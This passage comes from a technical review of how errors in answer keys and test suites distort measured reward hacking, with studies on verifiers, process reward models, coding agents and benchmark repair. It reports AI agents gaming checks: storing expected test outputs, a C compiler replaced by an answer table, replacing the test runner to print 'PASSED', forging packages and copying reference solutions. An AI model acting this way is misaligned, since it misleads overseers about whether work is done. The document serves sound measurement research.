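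xVerify-3B, a verifier that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, did better. It accepted at most 1.1% of the answers for any of the six main patterns, and its average reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's throughout training. Because this compares averages, opposite errors on different answers could cancel out.

### Training against process reward models

To use a process reward model as an outcome reward, researchers combine its step scores into one score for the whole response. Agrawal and colleagues argue that these models accept too many wrong steps because correct steps dominate their training data. In PRM800K, a large set of human-labelled steps, 73.1% of the steps but only 14.2% of the full solutions are correct. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the model they compare against, accepted 69% of the wrong steps in the PRMBench benchmark.

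They use a standard result to show why overrated steps matter. If training maximises the reward r minus a penalty for moving away from the original policy, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each step by exp(r/λ), where λ sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescales. With λ = 0.2, a wrong step that scores 0.9 instead of 0.1 gets about 55 times the weight before rescaling.

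Gupta and Joshi report that GSM8K accuracy fell from 71.11% to 31.16% in a training run of this kind, which they attribute to Agrawal. They classify the result as divergence followed by collapse. The PRISM paper also reports 31.16%, as the accuracy of a Qwen2.5-1.5B policy after GRPO with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the reward, so the two sources probably describe the same run. However, the PRISM paper's table does not give the untrained policy's accuracy. This comparison uses the GSM8K answer key only to measure accuracy.

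If 71.11% was the starting accuracy, the share of answers that the key rejected rose from 28.9% to 68.8%. The correction formula shows how much of that rise an imperfect gold could explain, with every wrong answer counted as a failure:

| Assumed errors | True failure rate before | True failure rate after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect gold | 28.9% | 68.8% | 40 points |
| α = 0.02, β = 0.14 throughout | 17.7% | 65.3% | 48 points |
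| α = 0.02, β rising from 0 to 0.14 | 29.5% | 65.3% | 36 points |

The assumed β of 0.14 is the average from Huang and colleagues' audit, which is high for GSM8K because its answers are plain numbers. Constant error rates make the measured rise smaller than the real one. Even if β rose from 0 to 0.14 during training, errors in the gold answers would explain only about four of the 40 points.

For gold errors to explain the whole fall, the checker would have to reject 56% of the correct answers after training. Comparing plain numbers would not cause that, but extracting the final answer could. A process reward model may not reward a policy for marking its final answer, so the policy might stop marking it, and a strict extractor would then reject correct work. If this explained the whole fall, about 58% of the rejected responses would be correct, or about 29 in a sample of 50. Unless an inspection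 finds something like that, most of the fall is probably real.

Agrawal and colleagues then trained the reward model differently. PRISM learns from pairs of possible next steps by minimising −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the correct and the wrong step and σ is the logistic function. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. To get difficult wrong steps without new human labels, they took a later step from the same solution and presented it too early, for example by giving the final root of an equation before the simplification that leads to it.

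PRISM lowered the share of wrong steps accepted in PRMBench from 69% to 47%, but raised the share of correct steps rejected from 4% to 13%. With PRISM as the reward, the Qwen2.5-1.5B policy scored 42.53% on GSM8K, 11 points above the run with the original reward model. If the policy started at 71.11%, training with PRISM still lowered its accuracy by almost 29 points.

Gupta and Joshi also cite an experiment that measures exploitation without an answer key. The researchers trained a policy with GRPO against a process reward model, then rephrased its responses. Rephrasing removed 43% of the reward gained in training, which suggests that much of the gain came from wording.

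Here the gold is the same reward model applied to the rephrased text, so errors in answer keys and test suites do not affect the result. However, the test assumes that rephrasing preserves the reasoning. If rephrasing damaged some correct steps, lower scores for those steps would be correct, and 43% would overstate the effect of wording. The test also misses wrong reasoning that the reward model accepts in any wording. The 43% is therefore a share of the reward gain and provides little information about e. Checking final answers before and after rephrasing would show how often rephrasing changed them.

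### Best-of-N when the key also affects selection

Agrawal and colleagues also compared PRISM with the original reward model in what they call best-of-N. Their version groups the responses by final answer, adds up the scores in each group, and returns the answer with the highest total. One overrated solution therefore seldom decides the outcome, so the experiment tests the reward model's highest scores less severely than ordinary best-of-N, which returns the single highest-scoring response.

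Grouping the answers can introduce another comparison error. Suppose three correct solutions end in 1/2, three others end in 0.5, and four wrong ones end in 1/4. If each correct solution scores 0.8 and each wrong one 0.7, the correct answer should win by 4.8 to 2.8. If the program doesn't recognise that 1/2 and 0.5 are equal, each form gets 2.4 and the wrong answer wins. The gold would then correctly mark the selected answer as wrong, and the failure would look like exploitation even though the reward model scored every correct solution higher than every wrong one.

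PRISM improved best-of-N accuracy by up to 33% and did best in all the reported settings. The researchers checked mathematics answers against answer keys and code against the tests in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Their mathematics evaluation used the problems from AIME 2024 and a sample of 100 problems from MATH-500, so each problem in that sample is worth one percentage point.

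Grading with an answer key might underestimate PRISM's advantage, because a stricter reward model gets no credit for rejecting unsound solutions that reach the right answer. The researchers did not read the selected solutions to check.

An informal experiment on MATH problems tested a reward model that was misleading by design. A 1.6-billion-parameter model wrote many solutions to each problem, and a classifier trained on about 15,000 pairs of correct and incorrect answers chose the best one. As the number of solutions grew, accuracy often rose and then fell. The experimenter then changed the score to:

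(1 − ε) × R_weak − ε × R_strong

R_weak is the classifier's score. R_strong is a better judgement of correctness, taken either from a stronger model or directly from the dataset's labels. A small ε leaves the score almost unchanged but favours the worse of two nearly tied solutions. Accuracy fell substantially before the weak classifier's score dropped noticeably.

When R_strong comes from the dataset's labels, the gold also affects which solution is selected. The modified score favours any solution that the gold rejects, including correct ones rejected by mistake. Suppose all 32 solutions to a problem are correct, and the checker has an independent 5% chance of rejecting each correct answer. There is an 81% chance that it rejects at least one of the 32, in which case the modified score would favour a rejected solution and the experiment would count it as wrong.

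The measured damage is therefore probably too large, although many of the weak model's solutions really were wrong. Using one checker's labels for R_strong and another's for measurement would avoid most of the problem. The experiment also only reranked fixed solutions, so it does not show how a misleading reward model would affect training.

### Held-out tests as a detector

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) studied how well held-out tests detect exploitation in coding tasks. The researchers gave three coding agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, with no learned reward model and no training. Each agent worked for up to ten minutes in a folder containing some of the tests, which it could run, read or edit. The researchers held back 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten, and treated a program as suspect if it passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one.

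They also looked for edits to the test files and had language models judge the code. People reviewed the programs that these methods flagged. Of the 14 submissions that passed only the visible tests:

- 7 were hacks, such as programs with stored answers to known tests.
- 3 were heuristics, which work for many inputs but don't solve the general problem.
- 4 were honest attempts. Three of these were too slow and one missed an edge case.

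The last four are false alarms if the researchers want to know whether the agent cheated, but not in a measurement of e, because a program that misses an edge case or exceeds a stated time limit is wrong.

The held-out tests also missed some bad programs. In three cases, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, submitted a heuristic that passed every visible and held-out test because the benchmark's tests covered the input range poorly. Adding held-out tests from the same collection does not help much when the whole collection has the same gap.

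The paper's percentages can be converted into counts for Claude Code on the 145 problems whose tests matched their descriptions:

| | Passed held-out tests | Failed held-out tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 61 | 2 | 63 |
| Hack or heuristic | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 64 | 6 | 70 |

All 70 programs passed the visible tests. The measured rate of hacks and heuristics is 6 in 70 (8.6%), and the rate after human review is 7 in 70 (10%). The held-out tests missed 3 of the 7 bad programs (α = 43%) and flagged 2 honest ones (β = 3%), and the two rates are close only because these errors nearly cancel. If the two slow programs also count as wrong, the true rate is 9 in 70 (12.9%).

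These counts are too small to give precise error rates, and the true α may be higher. The researchers only spot-checked programs that no method had flagged, so they may have missed a heuristic that passed every test and also fooled the language-model judges.

For the other nine problems, the tests rejected some valid outputs or contradicted the problem description. For one problem, the expected output was an arbitrary choice among several valid ones, so an agent could hardly pass without storing the expected answers or changing the tests. The agent running GPT-5 stored test answers on four of these nine problems, but on only one of the 145 others. Faulty tests can therefore both lead an agent to cheat and distort the measurement of cheating.

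### Weak and strong tests on the same programs

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger set of held-out tests. In its 30 tasks, agents build whole systems, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, while the held-out tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a held-out test would require both in one query. The reference solution for each task passes all the tests.

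In one run, an agent told to build a C compiler instead wrote a 2,900-line table of the expected output for each visible test program. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program that managed the agent kept the table because it chose the candidate with the highest visible score.

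Zhao and colleagues interpret any positive gap between the two pass rates as reward hacking, but the real compiler has a ten-point gap even though it stores no answers. A held-out test that combines features is harder to pass than a test of one feature. If each feature works in 90% of cases, independently of the others, a test that needs three of them passes about 73% of the time. The gap therefore overstates deliberate exploitation. In their own case studies, the researchers found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most large gaps came from features that did not work together.

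They also tried expanding the visible set with tests that combine features. The gap shrank from 35 points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler.

An experiment could show directly how much a weak gold distorts measured exploitation by optimising outputs against a learned reward model and then checking the same outputs with both a weak and a strong gold. None of the studies discussed here does this. SpecBench comes closest, but its agents, like those in EvilGenie, tried to raise scores that came from tests rather than from a learned reward model. The studies that did optimise against a learned reward model used a single suite or key for each benchmark.

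Evidence on reward models that judge code without running it is also limited. For example, PRISM's LiveCodeBench experiment uses the benchmark's tests as the gold standard. Gabor and colleagues found faulty or overly strict tests in about 6% of the hard LiveCodeBench problems they used, so similar errors may affect PRISM's results. These errors would have little effect on a large difference between two reward models unless one of them preferred the valid outputs that the tests reject.

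Gupta and Joshi report another example from Plesner and colleagues, who replaced the test-based reward with verdicts from language models. The best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. If these are pass rates on weak tests with an α of 0.09 and a β of 0, the earlier estimates for the original MBPP tests, the true rates are about 0.67 and 0.86, which is a slightly larger difference.

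### Findings that gold error could reverse

Some findings hold under any reasonable answer key or test suite. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of a policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", because the language-model judge accepted it. In another experiment, 5 of 10 training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty outputs, which no answer key would accept. Anyone who reads the outputs can also see that the memorised compiler and Huang and colleagues' gibberish are wrong. The fall in GSM8K accuracy is too large for ordinary checker errors to explain, although nobody has ruled out an extraction failure.

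Smaller differences are less certain. On the six mathematics benchmarks that Huang and colleagues used for evaluation, the policy trained with the exploited verifier averaged 55.6% at its best checkpoint, against 55.0% for the policy trained with Math-Verify alone. If the evaluation program rejects 5% of the first policy's correct answers and just over 6% of the second's, the second policy is actually better. In the researchers' own audit, the recall of a single rule-based checker varied by 9 points between datasets, so a one-point difference in rejection rates between policies is plausible.

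The policy trained with the off-the-shelf verifier averaged 57.3%, 2.3 points more than the policy trained with Math-Verify alone. For that lead to disappear, the evaluation program would have to reject about 9% of the Math-Verify policy's correct answers, compared with 5% of the other policy's. It probably rejects a smaller share of the Math-Verify policy's correct answers instead, because it is also rule-based, and training with Math-Verify discourages answer forms that Math-Verify rejects by giving them no reward. The true lead would then be larger than 2.3 points.

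Lucky guesses also make the harm in the science experiment look smaller. Huang and colleagues tested those policies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option questions. The untrained policy scored 36.4%, the one trained with Math-Verify 41.4%, and the one trained with the exploited verifier 35.9%. If a policy guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, α is 0.25 and the corrected scores are 15.2%, 21.9% and 14.5%. This correction widens the gap between the two trained policies from 5.5 points to 7.3.

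PRISM's smaller training results depend on very few problems. The AMC scores of 3.61% and 9.64% correspond to 3 and 8 correct answers out of 83. PRISM trailed the original reward model on two other benchmarks, by 0.4 and 1.0 points. The paper gives one score per benchmark and no measure of variation between runs, and at accuracies this low a few lucky guesses could change the order. Only the 11-point lead on GSM8K is too large for small differences in β to reverse. The checker would have to reject at least 27% of the correct answers from the policy trained with the original reward model to reverse that lead.

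The 5.9-point drop that Gui and colleagues found on Python tasks with Eurus-RM-7B, between N = 2 and N = 32, falls between these cases. If the true accuracy was 60% at both points and the tests made no errors at N = 2, the tests would have to reject about 10% of the correct programs selected at N = 32 to produce this drop. Zhang's experiment suggested a β of about 8% for the extra MBPP tests, so an error of that size is possible. But β would have to rise with N, which would happen only if the reward model gave higher scores to correct programs that the tests reject than to those they accept. Reading the rejected programs at N = 32 would show whether they were correct.

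Rankings of reward models are especially sensitive to wrong labels. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* that scores on existing reward model benchmarks correlate only weakly with how well the resulting policies perform. They recommend comparing responses that differ mainly in correctness, making many comparisons, and collecting responses from various models.

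The first recommendation removes clues such as length, but it also makes the benchmark depend more on the accuracy of its correctness labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pairs have the wrong label. Reward model A judges 900 pairs correctly, including all 50 of these. Reward model B judges 880 correctly but agrees with the wrong label on all 50. The benchmark would score A at 850 and B at 930, and so rank the worse model first. A reward model trained on labels from the same checker is the most likely to benefit from such errors.

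Kim and colleagues also evaluate benchmarks by how well they predict the degree of overoptimisation, which is how far true quality falls behind the reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that studies of this kind generally follow Gao and colleagues in using a larger learned reward model as the gold standard. A benchmark designed to predict overoptimisation inherits any errors in that gold standard. Kim and colleagues found that an extremely high correlation with overoptimisation came with a lower correlation with some measures of downstream performance, and they advise against making a high correlation with overoptimisation the final goal.

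The table lists the likely effect of gold error on each result. "Too low" means that the study probably underestimates exploitation.

| Study | What was optimised, and how | Gold | Known or likely error | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, training reward | Fine-tuned verifier, GRPO | GPT-4o with the answer key | Shares labels with the verifier and may accept some exploits | Too low |
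| Agrawal and colleagues, training | Process reward model, GRPO | Benchmark answer keys | Constant errors shrink the fall, but missed final answers would enlarge it | Probably too low, unless extraction failed |
| Agrawal and colleagues, best-of-N | Process reward models, score-weighted vote | Answer keys and LiveCodeBench tests | Accepts unsound solutions with right answers | PRISM's advantage may be too small |
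| Rephrasing experiment cited by Gupta and Joshi | Process reward model, GRPO | Same reward model after rephrasing | Rephrasing may damage sound steps, and some exploits survive it | Either direction |
| Deliberately misleading reward model | Modified classifier score, best-of-N | MATH labels | Selection can favour correct answers that the gold rejects | Too high when the labels supply R_strong |
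| Gui and colleagues, Python tasks | Eurus-RM-7B, best-of-N | Extended MBPP tests | Rejects some correct programs | Probably too high |
| Gabor and colleagues | Visible tests, agents without training | Held-out tests, then human review | Misses heuristics and flags some honest attempts | Slightly too low for Claude Code |
| Zhao and colleagues | Visible tests, agents with search | Held-out tests that combine features | Held-out tests are harder | Too high for deliberate exploitation |
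| Kim and colleagues | Reward models, compared by degree of overoptimisation | Depends on how overoptimisation is measured | Inherits the errors of that measure | Ranking could change in either direction |

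## Generating stronger tests, and the new errors they bring

Adding tests to a weak suite lowers α, the share of wrong programs that it accepts. But each new test can also reject correct programs, so β usually rises. Both changes raise the measured exploitation rate, but only the drop in α brings it closer to the true rate.

### Building the new tests

Consider again the function that should return the second-largest distinct number in a list, and the wrong program that sorts the list and returns the next-to-last element. A developer can strengthen the two-test suite that accepted it in five steps:

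1. Mutate the existing inputs. Changing the 1 in [3, 1, 2] to a 3 gives [3, 3, 2], on which the program returns 3 instead of 2. EvalPlus creates most of its inputs this way.
2. Write an input generator, a short program that produces random lists, including ones with repeats or a single element. Add a validity check that discards inputs the task rules out, such as a list containing text.
3. Run the reference solution on each new input and record its output as the expected value.
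4. Collect programs known to be wrong and keep the inputs on which they disagree with the reference. The list [5, 5, 3] separates the sorting program from the reference, but [9, 4] does not.
5. Run the finished tests on the reference solution and discard any that it fails.

The last step matters most when a person or a model writes the whole test, as in repository tasks, and not just the input.

However, the reference is only one correct program. Suppose the generator produces a list of fifty million numbers, which the reference scans once within the time limit. A correct program that sorts a copy of the list exceeds the limit and fails, although the task never mentioned speed. Checking the test against the reference would not reveal this problem.

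According to Rajan, HardTestGen (2025) generates tests for training models on algorithmic problems and checks them against reference solutions. UTBoost (2025) and SWE-ABS (2026) add tests to SWE-bench and reject agents' patches that had previously passed. A suite rejects more patches when its α falls or its β rises, so a count of newly rejected patches does not show which has changed.

### Generated tests in CodeContests

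CodeContests was an early attempt at this scale. DeepMind published this set of programming-contest problems in 2022 with AlphaCode, its system for solving them, and added generated tests to the contests' public and private ones.

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the resulting tests. It cites a finding from CodeContests+, a 2025 revision of the dataset, that only 67.1% of the mutated tests obeyed the problems' input rules. On more than 4,000 problems, the tests rejected nearly all correct submissions, which puts β close to 1 and ê close to 100% whatever the true rate. The tests also let wrong programs through. In a random sample of problems, 81 of 257 suites accepted more than 5% of the wrong submissions.

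Chambon and colleagues rebuilt the tests because they wanted a training reward for programs that are both correct and fast. For each problem, a language model wrote ten input generators, each of which produced a batch of 15 inputs. The expected outputs came from up to ten human submissions that had already passed the original tests. The team kept a batch only if at least two submissions gave identical outputs on all 15 inputs.

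Requiring two programs to agree is a weak check on a test's expected value. If both have the same bug, the expected value would be wrong. If a problem has several valid answers and both programs choose the same one, the test would reject the others.

### Fewer wrong passes, more wrong rejections

Chambon and colleagues then ran the new tests on human submissions with known verdicts. They define the false positive rate as the share of incorrect submissions that pass every test, which is α. On problem train/77, α fell from 20.28% to 3.00%, but the share of correct submissions that passed also fell, from 100% to 80.52%. That makes β 19.48% if all the submissions labelled correct really are correct. Averaged over the 257 problems, α fell from 8.27% to 2.11%, and the pass rate of correct submissions fell from 99.99% to 89.98%.

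The table puts these figures through the bias formula for three assumed true rates.

| True e | Train/77, original tests | Train/77, with new tests | Average problem, original tests | Average problem, with new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0% | 23.4% | 4.6% | 14.4% |
| 20% | 15.9% | 35.0% | 18.4% | 27.6% |
| 50% | 39.9% | 58.2% | 45.9% | 54.0% |

If 20% of the programs a reward model selected were wrong, the original tests for train/77 would understate the exploitation rate by 4 points, and the new tests would overstate it by 15. The new tests give a closer estimate only when the true rate e is above about 46% on this problem, or about 49% on the average problem. Youden's index also falls slightly, from 0.92 to 0.88 on average, so the new tests would show slightly less of any change in e.

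These values of β are upper estimates, because some "correct" submissions have real bugs that the original tests missed. On train/77, the new tests rejected 30 of 154 such submissions. Chambon and colleagues inspected the problem and concluded that it is hard and that the original tests missed many of its subtleties. If all 30 submissions are buggy, β is 0 and the new tests would measure 19.4% for a true rate of 20%. The original tests would then be worse than the table suggests, because they accepted all 30. The measured rate could therefore be anywhere from 19.4% to 35%, depending on how many of the 30 submissions are buggy, and someone would have to read them to find out.

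The results on other problems were clearer. On one, the new tests caught 26 wrong submissions that had passed before and rejected only three submissions labelled correct, all of which had bugs. On another, the new inputs took so long to run that only 12% of the correct submissions passed. On a third, a generated input broke the problem's rules, and the pass rate of correct submissions fell to 48%.

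Individual problems differed widely from the average. The pass rate of correct submissions did not change on 121 of the 257 problems, but it fell by more than 50 percentage points on 20 others. An exploitation study with many outputs from a few problems like those 20 could have a β far above 10%.

### Filtering the generated tests

Chambon and colleagues filtered the raw tests before using them as a reward. They removed a test if more than 20% of the correct submissions ran out of time on it, or if more than 40% crashed or gave a wrong answer. They limited how many tests each rule could remove so that a few bad inputs would not erase a useful suite. They then dropped any problem whose suite still rejected more than 25% of the correct submissions or accepted more than 5% of the wrong ones.

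The first filter lowers β but can raise α again, because a test that many correct programs fail may also be the only one that catches a certain bug. The second filter changes which problems a study covers. It removed 867 of 3,928 problems (22%), including some that needed better tests. Of 50 problems that the researchers examined closely, ten received no usable generated tests, and on four of those ten the original suite accepted between 12% and 61% of the wrong submissions. Because the filter could only discard such problems, the remaining set leans towards problems that are easy to check.

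After filtering, the researchers also removed correct submissions that failed the new suite and wrong submissions that passed it. This gives cleaner training data, but α and β are both zero on the remaining submissions, so auditing the final suite with them would find no errors. An audit needs programs that were not used to build the suite.

As in Zhang's MBPP experiment, using stronger tests as the reward made little measurable difference to what the policy learned. Chambon and colleagues trained three models with the original tests as the reward, and again with the extra correctness tests added. On LiveCodeBench, whose tests were not part of the training reward, the models trained with the extra tests solved 1.1 to 2.0 percentage points fewer problems, a difference about as large as the variation between repeated training runs.

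### Repair tests written by models

For repository tasks, a new test is usually a piece of code that sets up part of the project, calls it and checks what happens. Rajan tried to automate this for SWE-bench Verified, where the tests served as a yardstick. The starting point was 11 tasks that an automatic score had marked for repair, 8 of which were truly hackable. For each one, the procedure had three stages:

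1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote tests that should fail on a known exploit.
2. A script ran each test on the reference solution and discarded it if it failed.
3. A model judge read each surviving test and voted on whether it would block the exploit.

Of the 105 tests that clearly passed or failed on the reference solution, 65 failed (61.9%). Rajan looked at six of the failing tests and found a definite bug in each. One used the wrong import path, for example, and another asserted that a function decodes text it is supposed to encode.

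A test that rejects the reference solution will probably reject nearly every correct solution. If a developer added three unchecked tests to a suite, and each independently had a 61.9% chance of rejecting the reference, only about 5% of such suites would still accept it. With the others, the measured exploitation rate on that task would be near 100%.

The model judge was not much help. Across four versions of the procedure, it claimed 92 times that a test blocked an exploit, and running the tests could settle 61 of those claims. The judge was right about 31 of them. Of the tests behind the other 30, 14 failed on the reference, and 16 passed on both the reference and the exploit and so did not block it. With the reference check in place, the judge was right about 26 of 42 claims (62%).

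In the version without the reference check, the judge reported that 7 of the 8 hackable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only 1. The version with the check did not do much better. The judge reported 5 repairs, of which 2 were real, but Rajan traced part of that result to a mistake in the pipeline. A later run had overwritten the exploit file, so the model wrote tests against 20 exploits, 19 of which differed from the ones Rajan had verified.

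Another script applied the parts of a patch that fitted, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway, so it could reject a correct patch after applying only part of it. Neither fault produced an error message.

### What a verified test establishes

Rajan later required every repair test to pass on the reference solution and fail on the wrong patch when run. The audit eventually classified 324 patches in the SWE-smith training data, which had been selected for passing the tests, as wrong fixes. The procedure produced a verified test for 290 of them (89.5%) and for all 9 wrong fixes found in the Open-SWE-Traces sample.

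The earlier 1 of 7 and the later 290 of 324 count different things. A SWE-bench task counted as repaired only if tests blocked every known exploit, whereas a wrong fix in the training data needed only one test to catch it. SWE-smith's small artificial bugs may also be easier to test. The later procedure also counts only tests that work, so failed attempts lower the yield but stay out of the suite.

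A verified test is known only to accept the reference solution and reject one particular wrong patch. Rajan's audit of DeepSWE gives some idea of how such tests behave on other patches. The audit confirmed 12 wrong patches on 8 tasks and produced tests to reject them. When run on all 437 passing patches for those tasks, from every model on the leaderboard, the tests rejected 31. Nobody has reviewed the 19 rejected patches that were not among the original 12. The tests caught more errors than they were written for if all 19 are wrong, but they reject about 4.5% of the correct patches if all 19 are correct.

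Checking a suite against several correct and several incorrect patches is much more demanding. Rajan cites SWEPatchTest (2026), which found that only 9.21% of the suites written by language models accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones.

Some projects repeat the process, with one agent attacking the tests and another fixing them. Rajan cites a study in which such a loop lowered Claude Opus 5's success rate in attacking Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.9% to 12.1%. But a failed attack is weak evidence that a correct solution would pass, so such a study also needs to report β.

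Tests written against one model's mistakes can also bias a comparison. Suppose two reward models both have a true exploitation rate of 20%, and the original tests miss 30% of the wrong programs from each, so the measured rate is 14% for both. A researcher then writes new tests from the wrong programs that reward model A selected. If the miss rate α falls to 5% for A but only to 20% for B, the measured rates become 19% for A and 16% for B. The new tests catch more wrong programs from both models, but they make A look worse than B. Drawing the wrong programs equally from both reward models would reduce this bias.

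### Mutating the answers instead of the inputs

An attacker looks for shortcuts, so it may overlook a checker that is too tolerant. Agents in Terminal-Bench-Science submit results such as fitted parameters or reconstructed maps. For tasks in this benchmark, Rajan corrupted the reference's output in known ways, such as by adding noise, shuffling rows or replacing numbers with missing values, and then ran the corrupted outputs through each task's real checker.

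Five of 40 checkers accepted clearly wrong output beyond their stated precision. One of them checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks when the positions of the minima were missing. None of the attacks had broken any of these five tasks.

The method needs no language model, and it would suit the answer checkers in mathematics, where Xin's off-by-one changes worked similarly. It cannot determine how much error a checker should tolerate. One checker accepted a map of magnetic susceptibility after Rajan multiplied every value by 1.34. Rajan did not repair that checker, because only someone who knows the field can say how much error is acceptable.

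### Repairing SWE-bench Pro by hand

The repair of SWE-bench Pro shows what people can do when they have more time. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) started from the 731 public tasks. Language models and a human auditor flagged 200 of them, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging the flags, about two hours per flagged task. After a final review of the whole set, the team had repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642.

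Dan and colleagues treated the two kinds of error differently. They repaired 357 tasks for defects that make correct solutions fail, such as tests for behaviour that isn't in the instructions. One task was to write a program that lists the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test required the name "Sample", but agents following the instructions reported "Sample.app". The engineers added an instruction to remove the ending, and all five systems in their comparison then solved the task, which no system had solved before.

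The engineers corrected the instructions and almost never changed a hidden test. They released a correction only if a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, could follow the new instructions and write a program that passed the hidden tests. This is a stronger check on β than running the reference, because the second engineer might reasonably have solved the task in another way. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu and colleagues also rewrote the descriptions of 1,233 training tasks to state what the tests require, but left both the rewriting and the judgement to a language model.

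Suites that were too weak got much less attention. Dan and colleagues classified 34 tasks this way. In one, the tests for a new cache covered only error conditions, so a cache that never stores anything would pass. The engineers discarded 33 of these tasks without writing new tests and added a single check to the other.

The search for weak suites was also limited. One audit looked for behaviour that the tests did not cover, but only by reading the files. The other examined failed attempts, which rarely expose a weak suite. Finally, the team confirmed that the reference solution passes every task and that an empty patch, the easiest wrong patch to reject, fails every task.

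The new version of the benchmark closes several routes by which an agent could pass without a working patch. The original ran the tests in the same container where the agent had worked, so a script that replaced the Python program with one that prints "PASSED" got full marks. Some agents also forged software packages that they could not download. The new version copies the agent's patch into a clean container before testing it, which removes changes made outside the patch. It also blocks internet access, because one model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved.

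### How the repair changed the scores

Liu and colleagues tested the same models on both versions, using the benchmarks as a yardstick:

| Model | Original version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, before training | 25.0% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, after training | 38.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 31.9% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after training | 39.6% | 70.2% |

The 9-billion-parameter model improved by 7.7 points on the original version and by 21.4 on the repaired one. The bias formula predicts a difference in this direction, because a high β shrinks every measured change. If the original tests reject every correct solution to a task, a policy that learns to solve that task shows no improvement on it. Some of the difference comes from the 89 discarded tasks and the new grading procedure, and Liu and colleagues did not separate these causes.

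### An attack on the repaired benchmark

Rajan attacked the repaired version after its release. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted each of 100 sampled tasks twice, once with only the information an agent normally gets and once after also seeing the tests. A passing patch counted as a hack only if it failed an additional test that the reference solution passed.

The attacker hacked 23 of the 100 tasks, with a 95% interval of about 16% to 32%. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries, but it only contained a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option meant to reject untrusted arguments, but it rejected only the two arguments used in the tests. On a further 35 tasks, a patch passed but Rajan's checks did not establish whether it was correct, so the true share could be well above 23%. Models made all the judgements about which patches were wrong.

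The attack succeeded less often on three other benchmarks released in 2026: 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE, 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1 and 1 of 67 in Terminal-Bench-Science.

On the repaired SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks. Dan and colleagues say that the strongest systems fail fewer than 1% of tasks on a correctly graded set. Rajan's result casts doubt on whether the set is correctly graded, but only inspecting Claude Opus 5's 638 passes could show how many are wrong.

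People preparing training data face the same choice between repairing a task and discarding it. *The Verification Horizon* describes discarding tasks when a model judge found that their tests did not match the instructions. The policy trained on the remaining tasks did better on the original SWE-bench Pro and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. Discarding is quick and adds no faulty tests, but an exploitation study that discarded tasks would not measure the reward model's behaviour on them.

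### Reporting both suites

A researcher who has both the original and a strengthened suite can run both on the same outputs, report the two exploitation rates and inspect the outputs on which they disagree. The error rates for train/77 show how much this can recover. Suppose a reward model accepts 1,000 programs, of which 200 are wrong, and the original suite never rejects a correct one:

| | Wrong programs | Correct programs | Total |
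|---|---|---|---|
| Both suites reject | 159 | 0 | 159 |
| Only the strengthened suite rejects | 35 | 156 | 191 |
| Both suites accept | 6 | 644 | 650 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The measured rates from the two suites are 15.9% and 35.0%. The researcher doesn't know the two middle columns, but can read a random sample of 60 of the 191 disputed programs. On average, 11 of the 60 will be wrong, which implies 35 wrong programs among the 191. The estimated exploitation rate is then (159 + 35) / 1,000, or 19.4%, give or take about 2 points, which is close to the true rate of 20%.

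If the strengthened suite keeps all the original tests, the two suites can disagree only about programs that pass the original and fail the new one. If it corrects or removes some tests, as the repaired SWE-bench Pro does, some programs will fail the original suite and pass the new one. These need inspection too, because the original tests may have wrongly rejected them.

The researcher should finalize both suites before looking at the results for any reward model, and report how many disputed programs were wrong and how many correct. The number of correct programs matters because it can be large. In Zhang's MBPP experiment, fewer than half of the disputed programs were wrong.

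A researcher who inspects only the disputed programs won't find errors that both suites miss, such as the sorting program reordering the caller's list. To find those, the researcher also has to read a small sample of the programs that both suites accept.

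## Formal proof and program verification as gold

A proof checker is stricter than a test suite or a human reader. It accepts a mathematical argument only if every step follows from the rules of logic, and it accepts a program only with a proof that it meets its specification on every permitted input. The remaining risk is that the formal statement or specification does not match the task.

### What a proof checker certifies

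Lean is a language for writing mathematics and programs in a form that a computer can check. A Lean file contains a formal statement, with its hypotheses and conclusion, and a proof. A small program called the kernel checks each step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement is true, barring a bug in the kernel.

Measured against the formal statement, α is therefore close to zero, and a lucky final answer does not pass without a valid proof. β is also close to zero, because a complete and valid proof passes unless it exceeds the time or memory limit.

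The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes five steps between a problem and a reported score, and the kernel guarantees only the fourth. Someone poses the problem in ordinary language, someone translates it into Lean, a model writes a proof, the kernel checks the proof, and an evaluation program adds up the results.

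### A faithful statement, a weak one and a vacuous one

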